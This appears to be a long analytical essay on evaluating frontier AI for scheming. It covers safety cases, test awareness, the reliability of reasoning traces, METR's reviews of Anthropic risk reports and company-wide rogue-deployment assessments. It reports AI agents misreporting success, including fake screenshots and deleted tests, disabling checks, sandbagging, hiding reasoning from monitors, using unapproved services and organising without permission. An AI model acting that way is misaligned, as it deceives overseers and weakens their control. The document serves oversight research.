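No single method is enough, so Apollo Research has proposed combining them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) had already sketched how a developer could argue that scheming is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On October 1, 2026, Apollo narrowed the question to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely.

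| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Checkpoints from throughout training show no growing interest in outwitting overseers, and samples of the training data contain no rewarded cases | Training records in which the model deceived its overseers and scored well for it |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Skilled testers with enough time find none, in scenarios that the model does not recognise as tests | A clear, repeatable case of sabotage |
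| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Monitors covered every run, caught planted attempts and found no real ones | One confirmed attempt |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | The model cannot complete difficult covert tasks without revealing them in its reasoning | The model completes such a task while its reasoning looks innocent |

Tests of the finished model can't settle claims about its training. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection if it misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught and its reasoning doesn't reveal how it would act in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint may have shown the same tendency openly. If two neighbouring checkpoints behave very differently, assessors can look for the cause in the training data between them. They also need to know whether the model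 misbehaved in the training exercises themselves, where the developer's scoring would have repeatedly rewarded the misbehaviour.

Training can reward dishonesty without anyone intending it. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the published answer was wrong and correctly reasoned that training would favour it over an honest one. Seeking a high score may be a step towards subversion, though it is not yet subversion itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found that as this kind of training progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

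The claim about internal use is absolute, so a single attempt refutes it, but finding no attempts supports it only to the extent that monitoring would have caught them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) ask whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether they can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own models. If monitors cover 90% of runs and catch 80% of planted attempts, a real attempt has about a 28% chance of going unnoticed, or more if real attempts are subtler than the planted ones.

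### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and adapt its behaviour, is a problem for the claim about strong tests. A model might behave well only because it thinks someone is checking, and assessors would then learn little about what it will do when it thinks it is unobserved.

To measure a model's awareness of being tested, assessors usually have another AI model read its reasoning and count remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", which OpenAI's o3 occasionally made. OpenAI and Apollo found that the frequency of these remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. OpenAI also tracked metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the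 model, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Metagaming became more common in capability tests too. Counting is difficult because the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its overseers and graders, and researchers found these only after reading extensively themselves.

Testers can also compare two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail. OpenAI and Apollo told the model in one version that a high score would block its deployment, and in the other that a low score would. During training, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform, so it was responding to more than how much the scenario looked like a test.

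Neither method shows whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. To find out, testers have to add or remove that awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert misbehaviour rose when awareness was removed and fell when it was added. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo used special training to cut deceptive behaviour in o3 and o4-mini from about 13% to 0.4%, but The Decoder reports that part of this improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

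A simple experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models respond more strongly to such cues. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one scenario.

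Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra over three days in six environments. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51% of samples, Astra's output also expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

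That may seem too cautious, since Astra voiced no suspicion in about half the samples. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests and misbehaves at a rate *m* in the rest, the testers will observe misbehaviour at the rate

observed rate = (1 − a) × m

If Astra recognised only the 51% of tests in which it said so, an observed rate of 0.17% would mean that it misbehaved in about 0.35% of the others. But if it recognised 99.5% of the tests, including many in which it didn't say so, the same result would fit a rate of 34% in the rest, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may not be that bad, but its statements give only a lower limit on how often it recognised a test, so assessors can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Passing a test is little evidence of honesty if a scheming model would pass it too. Chen, Ghersengorin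 and Conitzer (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that assessors should allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically.

Assessors try to make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) put temptations to misbehave into coding tasks in Google's alignment research codebases. Gemini models rarely showed signs of suspecting a test. Assessors can also have a new model redo real tasks from past use. These tasks are harder to recognise as tests, but most offer little temptation, so assessors need many more runs.

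Assessors with access to a model's internals can suppress the activity that seems to accompany suspicion of being tested and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the original test made the model look safer than it is. No change doesn't show that the original result was accurate, because the assessors may have suppressed the wrong pattern. Apollo Research (2026) argues for white-box access partly because evaluation awareness can make tests of behaviour alone misleading.

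### GPT-6.2 Astra

The problem grew with OpenAI's next release. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

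Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading. The scores alone don't show that alignment got worse, but greater awareness of being tested makes an equal score weaker evidence of good behaviour. The omissions are more informative, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would likely hide such faults rather than show more of them. He also accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

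### Reasoning text as evidence

Written reasoning is often the best evidence of what a model intends, but training can make it unreliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. OpenAI warns that training against written reasoning may make a model better at avoiding detection.

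An invented example shows how the penalty could make the reasoning misleading. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks, discussing 90 in its reasoning and hiding 10. Afterwards, it takes 60 in the same tasks, discussing 30 and hiding 30. Shortcuts have fallen by 40%, but an assessor who relied on the reasoning alone would see a fall of two thirds and miss that hidden shortcuts had tripled.

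After training like this, a model's open admission is still strong evidence of misconduct, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well. An assessor therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how much weight to give a clean transcript.

Developers can also cause the problem indirectly. A developer who sees alarming reasoning might respond by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Apollo Research warns that doing this often enough becomes hard to distinguish from penalising the reasoning itself. Each change may seem sensible on its own, so an assessor would need the record of all of them.

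Results from o3 show how hard the remaining evidence can be to interpret. In a scenario about falsifying logs, misconduct fell from 95.2% late in capability training to 0.7% in the deployed model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. In the scenario where high scores would block deployment, both rates rose over the same period, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

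According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra had become much harder to monitor through its reasoning and could control what it wrote there. This weakens Apollo's claim that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Assessors can partly compensate by using tests in which misconduct leaves a trace outside the reasoning, such as a falsified label. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the US AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that policymakers also check whether developers meet minimum standards for keeping reasoning readable.

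### Contrived tests and ordinary use

Sceptics object that staged scenarios are a poor guide to ordinary use. Testers may give a model a goal, tell it to put that goal ahead of almost everything else, and then leave it an obvious way to cheat. The model may simply be following the instruction, or playing the part it seems to have been given. Krakovna and colleagues found some support for this view. In their realistic tests, Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did so when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. Apollo has also said it is unsure whether its advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 was too cautious.

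If a model deceives its overseers in 30% of staged scenarios, that doesn't mean it will do so in 30% of ordinary tasks. But researchers have also found such misconduct in real work, so it isn't limited to contrived tests.

Zhang's study for Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), covered 8,600 real coding sessions. An AI judge looked for agents that overstated their success or, without permission, weakened the review of their work. It counted a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained severe overstatement and 1.9% contained severe evasion of review. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

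In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The models, users and work may all have contributed to the difference, so 2% is not a general rate for coding agents. Most of this misconduct is far less serious than an attempt to undermine a developer's control. But these were real users doing ordinary tasks, and at a rate of 2%, a service with a million sessions a day would have 20,000 severe cases daily.

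Metagaming also occurs outside tests, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

Real use can also reveal problems that staged tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole runs. It then let a limited group use the model again.

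## Checking the developer's own safety argument

After measuring a model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour, a developer still has to argue from the results that a deployment is safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in detail how an outsider can check such an argument without running the model, and what the limits of this method are.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The table shows a short, invented safety case for a company that wants its engineers to use a coding agent called M.

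| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what is safe, where and for how long | Over three months of use by 500 engineers, the chance that M starts a rogue deployment is below 0.1% |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | M lacks the skill to start one, and monitors would catch an attempt in time |
| Evidence | Gives test results and records | M failed all 200 attempts in a replica of the company's systems; monitors caught 97 of 100 planted attempts |
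| Assumptions | Lists what must be true but remains unproven | M tried its best in the tests; the planted attempts resemble real ones; the monitors cover every run |
| Lapse conditions | Says when the case stops applying | The company retrains M, gives it new tools or loses its monitoring for an hour |

A reviewer can start by checking the arithmetic. M failed in all 200 attempts, so the 3/n rule puts its true success rate below about 1.5%. The monitors missed 3% of planted attempts. If M's success and the monitors' misses are independent, each attempt carries a risk of up to 0.045%, and three attempts would push the upper bound above the claimed 0.1%. The claim therefore depends on M making no more than two attempts in three months, but the company has offered no evidence about how often M will try. The company could provide that evidence, improve the monitors or make a weaker claim.

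Long arguments need particular care. If five steps must all hold and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, independently of the others, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion.

### Where a reviewer presses

The company may have left out a threat. The example covers only rogue deployments, but even if M never starts one, it could still slip a flaw into the code that trains its successor.

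A reviewer has to ask how a dangerous model would have scored on a safety test, as well as how this one did, because both safe and dangerous models may be likely to pass. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one that recognises the test would pass 90% of the time. A pass lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 9%. If a deceptive model would pass just 5% of the time, a pass would lower the estimate to about 0.6%.

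Other statements may be impossible to check. The claim that the monitors cover every run is evidence if the reviewer can compare the monitoring logs with a list of all runs. Otherwise it is an assumption, and the developer should label it as one.

Developers tend to extend a safety case to "similar" future models so they don't have to write a new one for every release. The reviewer should ask what measurable change would mean the case no longer covers a model, because a series of small improvements can add up to a very different model.

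### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for obligations its safety policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They examined nine routes to catastrophe for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including leaks, poisoned training data and rogue deployments. Their general argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

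METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. Anthropic also asked METR to comment on what it had removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). Readers could not have judged the cuts themselves, but METR confirmed that they were small, marked and reasonable.

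METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements that its assessment depended on, for example that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, which gives anyone who knows that an answer is wrong a chance to object. It then tried to interview staff who had not seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed one such employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

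METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low but makes three significant objections. Opus 4 might have learned to conceal misaligned aims by habit, without reasoning about it in writing. It might recognise tests in the same way, which would weaken Anthropic's alignment results. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

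During training, the model's written mentions of cheating fell at the same rate as the cheating Anthropic caught in the model's code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was not learning to hide its cheating. METR raised a smaller objection here: the evidence fitted both conclusions, because nobody knew what pattern to expect from a model that was learning to hide its cheating.

The most useful correction came from the checklist. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic also addressed many of METR's other points. An earlier draft of the review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones, and the final version contained three significant objections and nine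 minor ones.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote the next report to comply with its own safety policy, not just for practice, and published it in February 2026, shortly after launching Claude Opus 4.6. The company again concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. It also argued that monitoring and the model's limited abilities would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

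METR saw the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and a draft of the internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepts the overall conclusion but is "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios as tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some milder misconduct, so it might have missed worse. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small staff survey to estimate it.

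Anthropic's private answers to METR both helped and hurt its case. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had checked the missed environments by hand and found that they looked no more worrying than the rest, so METR treated the gap as a less serious objection. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of covert sabotage, so the model was probably less capable of it than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

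METR also found that Anthropic had left out a condition under which its safety case would lapse. The case would be much weaker if another major AI developer used Claude at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be less thorough than Anthropic's.

Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both versions and reached the same verdict on each, with the same main objections. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence exists only after launch, so a review that depends on it comes too late to inform the decision to launch.

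### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covered several kinds of risk, and METR chose to review the section on automated research. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and it treated the automation of AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

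Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support this claim because the model had reached the top of their range. In a code optimisation test cited by the AI education firm SmarterX, for example, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress.

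The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 2% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Surveying more people would not have solved this problem. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

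METR thought the survey's wording might also have led staff to understate what the model could do. The opening lines told them that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood, so the follow-up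 could only lower the result.

Even the original split was imprecise, because only 16 people responded. If they were a random sample, the five higher answers would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of comparable staff holding that view. METR considered the sample size only a minor problem, which seems right, because a larger survey would measure employees' opinions more precisely but would not show whether those opinions were correct.

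There is good reason to doubt the 16 employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used older tools, so it does not show that Opus 4.6 slows anyone down, but it does show that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The employees' estimates also varied widely, from 30% to 700% with an average of 152%, according to SmarterX. A single answer of 700% would account for about 44 points of that average.

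The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped, an error that would make a model look more dangerous, so this bias alone does not show that Anthropic understated the risk. METR was more worried that staff would be poor judges of what better tools could get out of a model they had used only briefly. That error could easily make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Anthropic had also left out the threat that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. Suppose carrying out experiments takes 80% of a project's time and choosing what to study takes 20%. If AI made the experiments almost instantaneous, the project would run about five times as fast, with people still choosing what to study.

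METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agrees because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any important field.

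METR published a second version of this review to account for corrections it expected from Anthropic, mainly a clear statement about the missing answer. These corrections resolved one significant objection and one minor one. METR still objected to the survey's answer options and to inferring a low risk from the lack of full automation.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and looks much more like a formal safety case. For misalignment alone, it makes eight numbered claims, several with their own supporting claims, and lists limitations. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Both points are close to METR's objections in March. The company also changed its threshold for automated AI research and its rules for reviewing and redacting risk reports.

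In the same report, Anthropic downgraded one of its own verdicts from February. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. METR had not reviewed the biological sections of the February report, but a careful reading would probably not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have needed to check whether the filters were running.

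METR reviewed two parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR had a private version and extensive other data, which it obtained for its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

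In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

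The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers the impression of a safety margin that the private estimate did not support. Only a reviewer with access to the private report could have noticed the difference in wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

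### Right conclusions and weak arguments

In its reviews of the pilot report, the Opus 4.6 report and both sections on automated research, METR accepted that the risk was low but criticised parts of each argument, sometimes severely. These positions are compatible because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a reviewer may have other reasons to believe it. In its early reviews, METR rated each claim separately for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim. In May, for example, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain whether that was enough to consider the risk low.

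The weak reasoning still matters because the next model may not have the same outside evidence of safety. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 came partly from weeks and then months of public use. No such record exists for a model on the day of its launch, or for one that only the developer's staff can use. If the developer makes the same poor argument for a more capable model, the conclusion could be wrong, and people would have no outside evidence to alert them to the error.

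The reviews also depended on Anthropic's good faith. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used to build its models. For the pilot, METR interviewed one employee, from a pool that included volunteers who had answered an open call. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May and October reviews. It did not use that right, and it let METR publish a finding that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, which is some evidence that it was not trying to suppress criticism. But a company with a veto could still block a more important review.

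The terms had improved by November, when Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Readers could then know that information had been withheld, though not what it was. In its assessment of research acceleration, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, in a commentary on the August report, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, provided the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

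Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong, apparently because nobody had looked closely enough. Reviewers therefore need ways to catch honest mistakes as well as lies, and access to the original records helps with both.

### OpenAI's evidence before training

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began to apply similar reasoning to training. Training can be dangerous because agents act in computer environments while they learn and may break out of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions) on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest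 planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check the models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the safeguards' computing overhead during development at 20%.

Requiring evidence before a run is a step towards a safety case, but a full safety case would also need a precise claim and a statement of which results would make OpenAI cancel or redesign the run. Without that statement, the company could keep testing until it got a result it liked. An outside reviewer should ask for the statement before the small-scale results come in.

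The argument also assumes that smaller runs predict the finished model's behaviour, because no one can test that model before training it. The reviewer would have to question this assumption. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A safety case for training therefore needs lapse conditions that apply during the run. For example, OpenAI could commit to stopping if a checkpoint shows a hacking ability that the smaller models lacked, or if the monitors detect an attempt to leave the training environment.

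## Assessing models that companies use before release

Companies usually use their strongest models internally first, often for months, so a safety test before public launch comes too late for much of the risk. They may never launch some of these models, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Companies use these models for a lot of their own work. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's audit of four companies, quotes Anthropic as reporting that AI writes "a large percentage" of its code, and Google as reporting that staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding. AI agents often have permissions similar to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of their actions. The agents also work on the research and infrastructure that will produce the next models, so errors or sabotage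 could affect those models too.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company, whereas cars and toys suit testing before sale because they mainly endanger the customer. Thieves may steal the model's weights, an employee may misuse it, or agents may pursue aims that nobody gave them. Withdrawing a model can end misuse by customers, but the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody is using them. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. It still considered tests before release likely to be necessary, since they can prevent many harms by customers.

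### Why assess a company over a period

Testing each model earlier would solve the timing problem but not cover the conditions in which the company uses it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast transcript, points out that an agent's opportunity to do harm depends on how secure the company's systems are. A model with an engineer's full permissions is more dangerous than the same model in a sealed sandbox. Companies also keep changing their models, tools and permissions, so a test of one model soon goes out of date.

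Risk also accumulates over time. Suppose that each week of internal use has an independent 0.5% chance that agents start a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one rogue deployment is 1 − 0.995^26, or about 12%. An assessment on launch day would come after all 26 weeks.

If assessors visit a company only at set intervals, such as every six months, the company could start using a much stronger model the day after they leave. A large jump in ability should therefore trigger an extra assessment.

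In November 2025 METR announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The Frontier Risk Report was the pilot.

### How the pilot worked

The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and details of how they used and monitored AI. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do and how fast their AI was improving.

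METR collected much of this information through a questionnaire. Cotra (2026), who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk, describes the process in *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance and design questions to fit it. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the material.

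METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the text of METR's public report, which was released on May 19. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. In some earlier evaluations, companies could approve the report.

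### Means: what the agents could do

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and information from the companies to judge what harmful actions agents could take. It also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents were strongest on long software projects in which they could easily check their progress.

With those skills, according to 80,000 Hours, the agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for had, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

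To keep such an operation going for weeks, the agents would also need to keep their logins working, create backup copies and communicate without leaving suspicious traces. If someone investigated, the cloud records and command histories would have to fit the same cover story. The agents METR studied made obvious mistakes at this kind of work, such as disguising suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

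METR also had Anthropic's best internal models judge 32 strategies for evading oversight, half of them effective and half not. The models scored near chance, but with so few examples their true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the result doesn't prove that they couldn't tell the strategies apart. Still, recognising a good strategy is probably easier than inventing one, and the agents did poorly on other tasks that depended on judgement. In one that 80,000 Hours cites, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

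### Motive: what they might attempt

METR's evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived someone or both. METR took them from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and what it did to avoid detection. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished a task. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight".

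The 44 incidents show what agents sometimes do, but not how often they do it. In METR's own tests, 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Companies report much lower rates. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, saying that cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible.

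An agent that cheats on a test does not necessarily want to run secretly. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The likelier motive is to finish a task or appear to, because agents usually have a limited computing budget, more computing can help them finish, and their training has rewarded them for appearing to succeed. For example, Opus 4.6 was told to use the older model GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

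Using a free service is still much less serious than secretly setting up a group of agents, so "plausibly" is about as strong a word as this evidence supports. METR gave little weight to staged tests of misbehaviour. That is sensible when models may recognise such tests, but it made the finding on motive depend more on inference from cheating. The Hugging Face attack, which was part of an attempt to cheat on a test, later made that inference much more convincing.

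### Opportunity: what the companies' safeguards allowed

Agents that inherit an employee's permissions can often start computing jobs just as the employee can, but access to model weights is more restricted. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access as of May 2026, and Google planned a similar rule. An agent working through one employee's account would therefore need someone else's approval before it could copy the weights.

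The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR also found weaknesses in the systems. The agents' dependence on written reasoning was another obstacle to a secret plan. All four companies said they did not use designs that let a model reason at length without putting its thoughts into words. As a further check, METR measured how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

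### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but lacked the means to make them "highly robust".

A rogue deployment is robust to the extent that it can survive the company's security and monitoring. According to METR, the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

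Both limits assume that the company is trying to stop the rogue deployment. They are of little use for estimating how long one could last if staff missed the signs or decided that an alarm did not matter, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. The reassuring half of the conclusion therefore depends on the company's alertness as well as the agents' lack of skill.

METR expected that lack of skill to be temporary, writing that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months". Better planning and stealth would be enough to cause this, even if agents' motives and permissions stayed the same. Companies are working hard to improve their agents' planning.

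The Hugging Face attack began less than two months after publication. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls expecting that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had spawned several others, not that separate agents had formed large teams. The attack does not neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they were running. But it shows that agents could organise on a large scale, without permission, before their developer understood what was happening. Both companies stopped the agents once they responded, so the attack is not evidence that agents could withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

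### How far the disclosed limits weaken the conclusion

Because companies could leave silently, readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left after a bad result. METR also names Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but it does not specify which pilot, so this is not evidence that Amazon withdrew from this one. The right to leave does little to weaken the conclusion about the four companies that stayed, but it is a strong reason not to extend the reassuring half of that conclusion to the rest of the industry, since companies with something to hide could easily leave.

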